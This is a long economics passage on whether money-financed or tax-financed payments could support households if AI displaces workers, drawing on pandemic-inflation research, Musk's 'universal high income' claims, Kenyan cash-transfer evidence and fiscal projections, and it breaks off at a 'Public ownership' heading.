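Lansing sorts studies of pandemic inflation by the main cause they identified, which was demand in eleven, supply in three, and a mixture in most of the others. Economists have continued to disagree. *The COVID era inflation surge* (Dynan and Wilcox, 2026) concludes that in the United States excess demand met supply that couldn't expand. A cross-country review on the Dallas Fed's website attributes the surge mainly to rising costs, although it acknowledges that US stimulus was much larger than support abroad.

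Part of the disagreement is about labels. Suppose a family uses its $2,800 as a down payment on a used car when dealers have few to sell, and the price goes up. Bernanke and Blanchard would count this as a shock in the goods market because wages didn't cause it, while Giannone and Primiceri would count it as demand because sales and prices rose together. Bernanke and Blanchard also say that commodity prices rose partly because demand was strong, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Trade data support the demand label for many goods. Lansing cites work by Levy showing that the quantity of imported goods reaching American consumers rose substantially, which wouldn't have happened if blocked ports had been the main problem.

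Lansing's results also depend on the data he uses. When he measures demand by job vacancies per unemployed worker, demand explains 48 percent of the variation in inflation since early 2020, compared with almost none before. When he uses the unemployment rate instead, demand and supply matter about equally, and in one version households' expectations explain 63 percent.

Even with better data, there would be no correct way to divide inflation between a stimulus and a supply disruption when it took both to cause it. Suppose an economy has spending of 100 and could produce 105. A stimulus that raises spending to 105 causes no inflation, and neither does a disruption that lowers capacity to 100. If both happen, buyers have 105 to spend on 100 worth of goods, and prices rise by 5 percent. Removing either the stimulus or the disruption would have prevented all of the inflation. Dynan and Elmendorf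 describe the US experience in similar terms in *Fiscal policy and the pandemic-era surge in US inflation*. Policymakers expected supply to meet the extra demand, and at that level of activity it couldn't.

Economists disagree less about how much fiscal support raised prices than about the overall roles of demand and supply. The estimates that isolate the effect of fiscal support are about three percentage points of inflation by the end of 2021 (Jordà), 5 percent on the price level by the same date (Arias) and 2.4 points over five years (Lorenzoni). The measures differ, but all three imply that the support raised US prices by several percent, and none implies that it caused most of the increase on its own.

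### What carries over to AI

The record of bond purchases after 2008 probably applies to an economy in which labor receives a small share of income. The money from such purchases first goes to people who own bonds. If AI shifts income toward those people, even less of the money would reach households that spend most of what they get. The purchases could still lower long-term interest rates and so encourage investment, including in data centers.

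The pandemic is a weaker guide to regular payments. People received money while the virus kept them away from restaurants and planes, so they bought goods that factories and ports couldn't supply fast enough. AI, by contrast, may expand what the economy can produce, and firms would have more reason to add capacity for customers whose income will last. *Fiscal Stimulus with Supply Constraints*, a theoretical paper, finds that limited supply amplifies inflation when a stimulus is large but temporary, while a persistent stimulus may lead firms to invest and become more productive.

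But making the payments permanent would also remove some of what held inflation down in 2020. Households saved more than half of the first payment, at least initially. People who expect $1,000 every month are likely to treat it as income and spend most of it, especially if they have lost a wage. Inflation also could not keep paying for the program as it did in Barro and Bianchi's estimates, because that worked only when investors had bought long-term bonds at low interest rates without expecting inflation. If the payments had no end date, investors would demand higher rates in advance.

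Payments that replace lost wages restore spending, but payments to people who are still earning add to it. Most of the pandemic payments went to people who were still earning. If AI displaced 10 million workers, a payment to all 270 million American adults would also mostly add to spending, unless taxes took the money back from those who didn't need it.

The three relief laws cost about 23 percent of a year's GDP. If they raised prices by between 2.4 and 5 percent, each 1 percent of GDP spent raised prices by about 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost almost 10 percent of GDP a year, so at that rate it would add roughly 1 to 2 percent to prices every year. This estimate is probably too low for an economy at full employment, because the pandemic payments began in a deep recession and households saved much of the money. It could be too high in a severe AI slump.

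The effect of new payments would also depend on the Fed. Arias and colleagues simulated the 2008 recession with transfers as large as those of the pandemic. Prices and output both rose, but by less than after 2020, because the Fed of that period would have raised interest rates sooner and further. In late 2026 inflation is above target and the Fed is already raising rates, so it would probably respond to new payments faster than it did in 2021. Workers would get the money, but higher borrowing costs would cancel part of the extra demand.

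Governments would again have to estimate how much the economy could produce, which they misjudged in 2021. Dynan and Wilcox conclude that fiscal policy should rely more on automatic stabilizers, meaning benefits and taxes that adjust without a new law when incomes fall. Unemployment insurance, the best-known example, would replace only part of the income lost to AI, because it normally runs out after about six months and excludes people who never found a first job.

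## Would AI's extra output keep money-financed payments from causing inflation?

New money doesn't raise prices if the supply of things to buy grows as fast as spending. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, relied on this idea when he called federal checks the best remedy for unemployment caused by AI. In a post reprinted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, he wrote that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". The logic is sound, but if new money covered the whole cost of even a payment near the poverty line, output would have to grow by about a fifth in the first year to keep prices from rising.

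Musk has not said how large the payments would be. In June he suggested sending people money directly from the Treasury but gave no funding mechanism or timetable (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). A month later he told The Economist that the Treasury should "issue people checks". Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, notes that he again gave no amount or eligibility rules.

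### The argument in its strongest form

Economists relate money to prices with the quantity equation:

money × velocity = prices × real output

Velocity is the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on newly produced goods and services. It was 1.41 in March 2026 for broad money (M2), according to Macrotrends' *M2 Money Velocity (1959-2026)*. The equation is true by definition, because both sides equal GDP in dollars. It predicts inflation only if velocity is stable. In that case, for small changes,

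inflation = growth of money − growth of real output

Steve Hanke, a monetarist at Johns Hopkins University, reasons from the same equation, as Tully (2022) reported in *Top economist Steve Hanke says the 'incompetent' Fed...*. Musk's claim about inflation is therefore fairly conventional, but his forecast for output is not. In March 2026 he predicted that the economy would be ten times its current size in ten years, or growth of 26 percent a year.

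If he is right and the money supply doesn't grow, prices would fall by 21 percent a year at constant velocity and halve in three years. A family with a $300,000 mortgage would still owe $300,000, but the value of its house and probably its dollar income would have fallen. Musk concludes that the government "MUST issue dollars to people" in such an economy.

He is right that the money supply would have to grow, but the government wouldn't have to send out checks for that to happen. The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation, so it would cut interest rates or buy bonds as prices fell. Checks would have an advantage if interest rates were already at zero, or if most people had no wages and owned no bonds.

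### What $15,000 a person would require

Paying $15,000 a year to each of about 340 million US residents would cost $5.1 trillion, or 15 percent of GDP. Broad money was $23.5 trillion in October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. If the state created all of the money for the payments, broad money would grow by 22 percent (5.1 ÷ 23.5) in the first year.

The table gives the output growth needed in the first year for several payments, at constant velocity.

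| Payment per person | Part financed by new money | New money | Growth needed for stable prices | Growth needed for 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | All | $13.6 trillion | 58% | 55% |
| $15,000 | All | $5.1 trillion | 22% | 19% |
| $15,000 | Half | $2.6 trillion | 11% | 9% |
| $15,000 | A quarter | $1.3 trillion | 5% | 3% |
| $3,000 | All | $1.0 trillion | 4% | 2% |

These figures assume that nothing else adds to the money supply. But broad money grew 5.9 percent in the year to October without any such payments, mostly because banks create deposits when they lend. If that growth continued, each growth rate in the table would have to be at least six percentage points higher.

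The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Its fastest year on record was 1942, when it grew by about 19 percent while mobilizing for war. Most published forecasts of growth from AI are far below 19 percent. In a cautious scenario from the think tank Third Way, AI raises GDP by a total of 1.9 percent by 2035.

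If output grew by 4.3 percent for a whole year while money grew by 22 percent, prices would rise by about 17 percent. If output grew by 26 percent, as Musk forecasts, prices would fall by about 3 percent. That growth would support a payment of this size, but not $40,000 a person at first. The US government's poverty line for someone living alone is about $15,000.

A fixed payment becomes easier to finance over time, because the same $5.1 trillion is added each year to a growing stock of money. Over ten years, broad money would roughly triple, so output would have to grow by an average of 12 percent a year to keep prices stable. But the payment would shrink from 15 percent of GDP to 5 percent. If it rose in line with GDP, money would have to grow by 22 percent every year.

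### If people hold on to the money

Prices rise less if people leave the new money in the bank, which lowers velocity. To keep prices stable with output growing at 4.3 percent, velocity would have to fall by 14 percent in the first year and by about 41 percent over five years. Velocity fell by about a quarter over the 12 years from 2007 to 2019.

A larger fall in velocity is possible. Broad money in Japan is about twice GDP, so velocity there is roughly 0.5. But Japan reached that level after decades of very low inflation and interest rates, which gave people little reason to move their savings out of the bank. People hold less money when prices are rising quickly, so velocity would tend to rise just when the government needed it to fall. AI agents that move idle cash into investments could raise velocity further.

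US velocity was about 1.4 before the pandemic, dropped to 1.1 in mid-2020 and has since recovered. That drop helps explain why the quantity equation gives a much higher figure than the pandemic evidence. If each 1 percent of GDP in payments raises prices by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, as the relief laws seem to have done, payments of $15,000 would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to prices in a year, compared with 17 percent in the calculation above. The lower figure is more plausible for the first few months, when many people would save the money or repay debt. Repaying a bank loan also destroys the deposit used, so broad money would grow by less than the payments. But households can't keep adding to their savings at that rate forever, and once they stop, inflation would move toward the higher figure.

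Changes in velocity can also make forecasts wrong in the other direction. In October 2022 Hanke expected the Fed's tightening to cause a severe recession. Broad money shrank over the following year, but people spent it faster and no recession came. The quantity equation is therefore a poor guide to prices over a single year, but it is more useful for payments that would increase the money supply by a fifth and then continue.

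### Taxes and publicly created money

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has advocated a basic income for decades, responded to Musk in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. He accepts that output could grow faster than the money supply but calls relying on this year after year "wishful thinking". He argues that the government would at some point have to tax wealthier people so that they spent less as the recipients spent more.

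Taxes remove money from people's accounts, so only the part of the payment not covered by taxes adds to the money supply. If taxes financed three-quarters of the $15,000 payment, output growth of about 3 percent would keep inflation at 2 percent, provided that bank lending didn't also add money. The taxes also need to fall on people who would have spent the money. Taxing away a dollar that a billionaire would have saved reduces the money supply by a dollar but hardly reduces spending.

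The lawyer Ellen Brown, founder of the Public Banking Institute, instead wants the Treasury to issue the money itself, free of interest. She argues that without that money, machines would produce goods that nobody could afford. Banks now create most new money by lending, and she thinks it should go to the public instead.

The case for money-financed payments is stronger than critics of money printing usually admit. Broad money grew by $1.3 trillion in the year to October. The state could have created all of that money and given it away, about $3,900 per resident, without making the money supply grow any faster, but only if banks had added nothing to it. Banks would have had to fund any growth in lending by persuading savers to exchange deposits for bonds or shares, and mortgages and business loans would have become more expensive. The new money would also have ended up as bank reserves, leaving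 open who pays the interest on them.

Brown's historical examples are mixed. She concedes that the American colonies tended to print too much paper money. She praises the "greenbacks" that Abraham Lincoln's government issued during the Civil War, but consumer prices in the Union rose by roughly three-quarters over the war. She also argues, mistakenly, that the world can never repay its debts because banks create the sum they lend but not the interest. Banks spend the interest they receive on wages, dividends and other costs, so borrowers can earn it back.

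Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, said Musk's plan would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. A government that creates its own currency can always make payments in that currency, so the danger is inflation, or the high interest rates needed to prevent it.

### Spending before output

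The checks could go out within weeks of a new law, but the extra output would take years. In 2026 the AI boom is adding to demand, because companies are buying chips, electrical equipment and construction work for data centers that aren't finished yet. This investment was part of the reason third-quarter growth was revised up (Courtenay Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The Fed's July report to Congress described rising inflation alongside growth driven by capital investment (Campbell, 2026, *Money supply features in first Fed monetary policy report under Warsh*).

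So far spending has grown faster than output. In the second quarter of 2026, GDP in dollars grew at an annual rate of 8.0 percent while real GDP grew at 1.5 percent, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures from before the September revision. The difference was due to higher prices. War had made oil more expensive, though Hanke told Fortune (2026) that oil only appeared to be causing the inflation. Either way, the economy had no surplus of unsold goods.

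Musk could reply that this is only the construction phase, and that prices will fall once the data centers and robots are working. He may be right, but to avoid inflation the payments would have to wait for the extra output, and many workers could lose their jobs before it arrived. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Vinod Khosla, an investor who also expects great abundance, predicts about five years of cost cutting before a "deflationary decade". If Khosla is right, people would most need the payments during those first years, when the payments would also be most likely to raise prices.

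Reason objects that a generous payment would lead people to work less, just when they should be moving into new jobs. This would reduce real output in the quantity equation. The reduction would be small if machines can do nearly everything. If the economy still needs those workers, output is unlikely to be growing at anything like 20 percent a year.

### Goods that stay scarce

Even if total output grew fast enough, some things could become more expensive. Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, objected that people with high-income checks would be "competing for the same houses, land, schools". Electricity could also stay scarce for years, because power plants and transmission lines take a long time to build and data centers use a lot of power. Human care is limited by the number of people willing to provide it.

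Suppose people spend 60 percent of their money on things AI can make and 40 percent on things it can't, and keep to that split whatever happens to prices. AI doubles the output of the first group and leaves the second unchanged. Real output then rises by 52 percent, using an index that weights each group by its share of spending. If the state creates enough money to raise total spending by 52 percent too, the results are:

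| | Quantity | Spending | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things AI can make | Up 100% | Up 52% | Down 24% |
| Housing, land and human care | No change | Up 52% | Up 52% |
| Whole economy | Up 52% | Up 52% | No change |

Official inflation would be zero, and Musk's prediction would have come true. But for a tenant who spends 60 percent of her income on rent and care, the cost of living would rise by about 15 percent. Some of her payment would go to her landlord as higher rent, which the landlord would have done nothing to earn. The 19th-century economist Henry George argued that landowners capture much of the gain from progress in this way, and he proposed taxing the value of land.

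These things may not stay scarce. Robots could make building cheaper where planning rules allow it, people who no longer commute could move to places with cheap land, and displaced workers could become carers. But these adjustments take time, and some require changes in the law, so a payment that started small and grew with supply would push up rents less than one that began at $15,000.

### Large payments in rural Kenya

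Even payments that are very large relative to an economy can have little effect on prices. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied a program in which the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. They randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part and varied the share of participating villages across areas, so they could measure how the money affected neighbors and local markets as well as recipients.

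At its peak, the program brought in about 15 percent of local GDP in a year, the same share that $15,000 a person would be in the United States. Prices rose by an average of 0.1 percent. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, and households that had received nothing also spent more. Local businesses sold more without investing much more, which suggests that they had been operating below capacity. For example, a miller who spends part of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without buying another mill.

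This is strong evidence that payments can raise output instead of prices when an economy has idle capacity. Because the researchers assigned the money at random, it is also better evidence of cause and effect than anything from the pandemic. An AI slump could leave capacity idle too. In the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe, output is 7.5 percent below what the existing machines and workers could produce. In an economy the size of the United States, that gap would be about $2.5 trillion a year. Payments smaller than the gap could close it, since one person's spending becomes another's income.

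The result doesn't apply to a country with 4 percent unemployment and inflation above target. Kenyan households also received the money only once, and it came from foreign donors, so it brought purchasing power from abroad. Villages could buy more from the rest of Kenya without much effect on national prices. A country that pays everyone can import more, but if it funds the payments with newly created money, its currency will probably fall and imports will become more expensive.

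### Letting inflation set the payment

A government could avoid forecasting AI's output by linking the payment to inflation. It would start with a small amount, raise it while inflation was below target and cut it when inflation was above. Some supporters of basic income call this a calibrated basic income. The payment would grow into a high income if Musk is right about abundance and stay small if he is wrong.

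A simple version of the rule, with inflation in percent, would be

monthly payment = $1,250 − $150 × (inflation − 2)

At 2 percent inflation, everyone receives $1,250 a month, or $15,000 a year. If prices stop rising, the payment goes up to $1,550. At 3.7 percent, the US rate in the year to November 2026, it drops to $995. The consumer price index rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, more than the Fed's preferred measure did. At that rate the payment would be $185, which would buy roughly a seventh of what $1,250 had bought a year earlier.

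Someone with a salary could cope with that, but a person living on the payment could not pay the rent. Social Security, the US public pension, instead pays more when prices rise. A rule that responded less to inflation would protect recipients better but do less to reduce it. Even the version above cuts household income by only about $600 billion a year for each percentage point of inflation. At the pandemic ratio, that lowers prices by less than half a percent, though the effect would be larger if most recipients had no savings.

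The rule would also respond badly to some kinds of inflation. If a war raised the price of oil, the rule would cut poor people's income without producing any more oil. Early automation can raise prices while it eliminates jobs, so the payment might shrink as more people came to depend on it. Cuts would come late. US inflation took about a year to pick up after the first pandemic checks, and a smaller check next month doesn't remove the money that people have already saved.

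The central bank would be reacting to the same inflation rate as the payment rule. If the Fed kept inflation at 2 percent by raising interest rates, the rule would not cut the payment, however high rates had gone. Households could then be receiving large checks while businesses couldn't afford to borrow. The rule would therefore also need to account for interest rates.

A safer design would use taxes to pay for a basic amount that people live on and that rises with prices. Newly created money could pay for a supplement that varies in response to inflation. Alternatively, the government could keep everyone's payment unchanged and raise taxes on people with high incomes when inflation rose, much as Widerquist suggests. Both designs protect people who have no other income, but they need a reliable source of tax revenue.

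## What could taxes, borrowing and public ownership pay for?

Higher taxes on capital income could pay to replace the spending that workers lose in a moderate AI slump. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost far more, roughly as much as the US federal government now collects in all taxes. Growth from AI would help to pay for it, but tax revenue would grow more slowly than the economy because most rich countries tax wages more heavily than capital income.

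### Why displacement strains a budget

When a firm replaces an employee with software, the government loses the income and payroll taxes on her pay. It gains some tax on the firm's extra profit, but usually less than it lost, and it may have to pay her unemployment benefits.

In fiscal year 2025, payroll taxes supplied about a third of US federal revenue, the personal income tax about half and the corporate income tax about 9 percent. Wages are roughly two-thirds of the income reported for the personal tax. If they also account for two-thirds of the revenue from that tax, payroll and income taxes on wages supply about two-thirds of federal revenue. About a quarter comes from taxes on corporate profits, investments, pensions and the earnings of business owners, which are partly pay for the owners' work. Customs duties and smaller taxes supply the rest.

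If output and government spending stay the same, the cost to the budget is

rise in deficit = (tax rate on labor − tax rate on capital) × fall in labor share

with the deficit and the labor share both in percent of GDP. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, use an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth of households and 15 percent for new capital income from AI. With that gap of 11 points, the fall of 3.4 points in workers' share of US income since 2021 would cost about 0.4 percent of GDP, or $120 billion a year. This is only a rough figure, because most workers pay less than 25.9 percent and part of the fall reflects depreciation, on which nobody pays tax.

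Even a ten-point fall in the labor share would cost the government only about 1 percent of GDP in lost tax revenue. Supporting the people who lost their pay would cost much more. If AI also makes the economy larger, total revenue can still rise, but more slowly than GDP. Anthropic (2026), an AI company that would owe some of the taxes now under discussion, warns that the current tax system "captures a shrinking share of a growing economy".

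### Four scenarios for the US budget

Dynan and colleagues start from a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | GDP after 30 years | Jobs | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
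|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points a year | 16% higher | No losses | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points a year | 16% higher | No losses | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 126% of GDP |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points a year | 16% higher | Unemployment 1 point higher, labor force participation 1 point lower | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 126% of GDP |
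| Capital wins | 1 point a year | 35% higher | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% of GDP |

In the third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work at any given time. For comparison, Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. In the third and fourth scenarios, other workers or additional machines make up for the lost labor, so job losses don't reduce GDP.

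Debt ends up below the baseline by 39 percent of GDP in the first scenario and 49 percent in the other three. Greater inequality helps the budget because the richest fifth pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for households as a whole.

The fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth as the second, yet debt falls by the same amount. If the gains went to both wages and capital within the richest fifth, debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP and end up at 81 percent, lower than today. The difference comes from taxing the gains at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent. Dynan and colleagues arrive at 15 percent as follows:

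- They assume that half of the new capital income is an ordinary return on new investment. Companies can deduct the cost of equipment so quickly that they pay an effective rate of about 6 percent on it. The rate for buildings is about 21 percent, and 10 percent is a rough average.
- The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. The corporate tax takes 21 percent, and shareholders pay an estimated 9 percent on what remains, for a total of 28 percent. Shareholders pay so little because they owe tax on a gain only when they sell, and their heirs never owe tax on gains made before the inheritance.
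- The average of 10 and 28 is 19 percent, which they cut to 15 to allow for tax evasion.

By the thirtieth year, the lower rate costs the government almost 3 percent of GDP annually. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. At 19 percent, debt would fall by roughly 65 percent of GDP instead of 49.

Much of the projected improvement may also be illusory. In the first scenario, higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points, and the effects of growth and interest rates on existing debt account for 7. The other 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security pensions rise with prices once people have retired, so they would fall behind wages. Spending that Congress sets each year, such as for defense, education and transport, would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

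Congress has historically kept most spending outside the largest benefit programs roughly stable relative to GDP. If all spending kept pace with the extra growth, debt would be only about 9 percent of GDP lower than in the baseline. Even if the whole improvement occurred, debt would rise from its current level in all four scenarios.

The scenarios also assume that people buy everything the economy can produce. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that shifting income to owners with high saving rates could leave demand short for a long time, but they don't model this. In the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe, revenue would fall along with output.

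### Public services in Europe

European governments pay for most health care and education, so their budgets depend heavily on the cost of those services. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model the 27 European Union countries, which together tax labor income at 37.0 percent and capital income at 19.6 percent. In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines and software rises by 5 percentage points in private industry and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, yet the deficit before interest payments rises by almost 1 percent of GDP.

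The formula above explains most of this increase. The labor share falls by about 4.5 points, and multiplying that by the 17.4-point gap in tax rates gives 0.8 percent of GDP. The remainder, less than 0.1 points, comes from the Baumol effect. Hospitals and schools have to match rising wages elsewhere but can automate fewer of their tasks, so their services become relatively more expensive.

This result assumes that governments expand public services by 11.3 percent, as much as people want. If they expanded services by only 7.3 percent, the deficit wouldn't change. If they didn't expand them at all, the deficit would fall by 1.5 percent of GDP. As in the United States, growth from AI improves the budget mainly when public spending shrinks relative to the economy.

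The model assumes full employment and keeps cash benefits constant as a share of GDP. Governments could offset the whole increase in the deficit by linking benefits to wages or prices, which grow more slowly than GDP in the model. Pensioners and people without work would then fall behind everyone else. The deficit rises more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because the gap between taxes on labor and capital differs by country.

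### What a universal payment would cost

The $15,000 payment discussed earlier would cost more than $5 trillion a year. Dynan and colleagues point out that this is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defense and interest, yet each person would get less than two-thirds of what Social Security pays the average retiree.

The gains in their fourth scenario could cover this cost only if they were taxed at a much higher rate. A 35 percent increase in today's GDP would be worth about $11.6 trillion a year. A tax rate of 15 percent would collect $1.7 trillion of that, and 25.9 percent would collect $3.0 trillion. Covering the whole payment would require 44 percent and leave none of the new revenue to reduce the debt. The gains would also take 30 years to reach that size.

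The net cost is lower, because many people would pay about as much in extra tax as they received. US GDP is about $97,000 per resident. If the government could tax all of it at a flat 15.5 percent, someone with an income of $97,000 would break even. Someone with $40,000 would gain about $8,800, and someone with $200,000 would lose about $16,000. The government can't actually tax all of GDP, so the rate would have to be higher. The gross cost still matters, because the government has to collect the full $5 trillion, and higher tax rates affect how much people work and invest.

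Canceling existing benefits would save money but could hurt poor people. According to research by Hoynes and Rothstein, cited by Dynan and colleagues, a universal payment would send a larger share of the money to middle-income households and to working-age adults without children or disabilities than current programs do.

It would take much less money to keep up demand. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, the capital share rises from 40 to 43 percent, and output falls because owners' consumption and firms' investment stay at 40. If the government takes an amount T from owners and gives it to workers, who spend all of it, their equation becomes

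JY − T = C + I

With J at 0.43 and C + I at 40, a transfer of 3 keeps output at 100. Workers still have 60 to spend and owners still keep 40, so the owners have little reason to cut their consumption or investment. In an economy the size of the United States, this transfer would cost about $1 trillion a year, a fifth of the cost of the universal payment. It would prevent the slump, but wouldn't by itself produce the boom that lower interest rates make possible in the model.

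Universal payments are harder to afford in poorer countries. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, calculate the cost of paying $1,000 a month to all, half or a tenth of the workforce in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Paying that amount to all 170 million people in the US labor force would cost about 6 percent of GDP. The same policy would cost 24 percent of GDP in a country with a GDP of $25,000 per person and half its population in the labor force.

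Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary unemployment benefits. In another simulation, an extra percentage point of growth a year pays for the benefits in every OECD country, even if unemployment rises by 20 points. But they assume that revenue grows in line with GDP, so they leave out the tax revenue lost when income moves from wages to capital. They also don't model rising debt or its interest cost. The result is therefore probably too favorable.

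### How much could governments borrow?

Borrowing is better suited to a temporary slump than to permanent displacement. A government can borrow to support incomes while demand is weak and reduce its deficit once people are back at work. Anthropic calls this textbook policy for a sudden rise in unemployment but thinks lasting displacement would require new sources of revenue.

The limit depends on how the interest rate compares with economic growth:

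yearly change in debt = deficit before interest + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt

with debt and the deficit in percent of GDP. If the two rates are equal and the government borrows 15 percent of GDP every year for a universal payment, US debt rises from 101 percent of GDP to about 250 percent in ten years. That doesn't count the deficits the government already runs.

If the growth rate stays above the interest rate, a government can run a deficit forever. With growth 2 points above the interest rate and debt at 150 percent of GDP, it could run a deficit before interest of 3 percent of GDP a year without debt rising relative to GDP. That would cover the transfer in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, but the United States already runs a deficit before interest of 2 to 3 percent of GDP.

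It is uncertain whether AI would create such a gap. The CBO assumes that faster productivity growth raises interest rates by about as much, while Fornaro and Wolf expect the natural rate to fall eventually. Dynan and colleagues estimate that debt would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP if interest rates didn't rise in the first scenario. A government that borrowed expecting low rates would be in trouble if they rose. In Wossnig's simulations, when a state promises a universal income without enough tax revenue, its debt grows explosively.

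### Comparing the sources of revenue

The table shows what it would take for each source to raise 1 percent of US GDP, or about $330 billion a year, if nobody changed their behavior in response. The universal payment would cost about 15 times as much.

| Source | What it takes to raise 1% of GDP | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital income | 4 more percentage points on all capital income after depreciation | Owners can delay gains, invest less or move profits abroad |
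| Tax on excess profits | A 25% tax on excess profits worth 4% of GDP | Raises nothing if competition removes those profits |
| Yearly wealth tax | 2% of $16.5 trillion of wealth | Private companies are hard to value |
| Value-added tax | A rate of about 2.5% on three-fifths of consumption | Falls mostly on people who spend what they earn |
| 3% levy on AI sales | AI sales of $11 trillion a year | The base is too small for years |
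| Sovereign wealth fund | $8 trillion of assets that return 4% | Someone has to pay for the assets |
| Individual equity accounts | $24,000 for every resident, returning 4% | They take decades to grow |

Capital income after depreciation, including what business owners earn, is roughly a quarter of US GDP. Raising 3 percent of GDP from it would therefore require increasing the tax rate on all capital income by about 12 percentage points. That would bring the 15 percent rate in the fourth scenario to about 27 percent, close to the average rate that the richest fifth of households pay now.

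Congress could raise part of the revenue without a new kind of tax. Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, would restore the top income tax rate from before 2017, raise the corporate rate to its historical level and end the exemption for inherited gains. He estimates that existing taxes reach about 60 percent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 percent of Americans, counting gains on shares they haven't sold as income.

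Higher taxes on capital normally reduce investment and slow growth. When demand is weak because owners of capital save too much, taxing those savings does less harm. But investment is a large part of demand, so a tax that discouraged companies from building data centers and factories could deepen the slump.

**Excess profits.** A tax on excess profits can avoid this problem by letting companies deduct their investments immediately. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and a company spends $100 million on chips. The deduction lowers its tax bill by $30 million. If the chips bring in $110 million a year later, the company owes $33 million, which repays the $30 million with 10 percent interest. The government has paid for 30 percent of the project and received 30 percent of the proceeds, so a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing with it. If the chips bring in $200 million,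 the government receives $60 million, twice what it put in.

A tax on excess profits, meaning those beyond an ordinary return, raises a lot of money only if AI makes those profits very large. Wossnig assumes that AI's owners collect excess profits worth about an eighth of GDP, so a 30 percent tax would yield almost 4 percent of GDP. Fornaro and Wolf assume that competition eliminates excess profits, in which case the tax would yield nothing.

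**Wealth.** California is considering a 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, paid over five years. Boll, Saez and Zucman, cited by Dynan and colleagues, estimate that the state's billionaires paid 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. It isn't clear that the US Constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

Wossnig models two ways the rich escape a wealth tax, based on European studies. At a 2 percent rate, they hide or reclassify about 1.5 percent of the taxable wealth and move about 4 percent of household shareholdings abroad, so the tax still raises most of the revenue it would if they did neither. Wealth taxes also reduce the concentration of wealth far more than an income tax combined with a universal payment does. These results are for a country that owns its AI companies, and the model assumes that demand never falls short.

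Dynan and colleagues summarize a proposal by Korinek and Lockwood, who expect capital's share of income to approach 100 percent and governments to rely increasingly on consumption taxes. A consumption tax can reach extraordinary profits after companies have earned them but before their owners spend them, so it is less likely to discourage investment.

A consumption tax misses much of rich people's income because they save it. In Fornaro and Wolf's model economy before AI advances, workers account for 60 of the 71 units of consumption. A 10 percent tax raises 7.1 units. If the government divides the money equally, workers, who are nine-tenths of the population, pay 6.0 units and get back 6.4, a gain of 0.4. If the same money came from a tax on capital income, they would gain 6.4. Exempting spending up to the average worker's level would protect workers, but it would leave only about 4 units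 of consumption to tax. A consumption tax is a poor way to move money from savers to spenders in an economy that already has too little spending.

**AI use.** Several American proposals would tax the use of AI directly. Wossnig lists a 10 percent surcharge proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo and a 3 percent levy on revenue suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other proposals would tax each token, the word fragment that a language model reads or writes. Some supporters want such taxes to slow automation as well as raise money.

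A fixed tax per token would quickly become unworkable. The writer Dave Friedman objects that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year, so a tax equal to 10 percent of the price today would be 20 times the price a year from now. Providers could also redefine tokens so that the same text contained fewer of them. A tax set as a percentage of sales would avoid both problems, but it would apply both to a hospital that uses AI to read scans and to a firm that has dismissed its staff. It would also favor foreign suppliers unless they had to pay it too. Researchers at the Brookings Institution prefer to tax AI through a value-added tax that exempts businesses' purchases.

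### Public ownership

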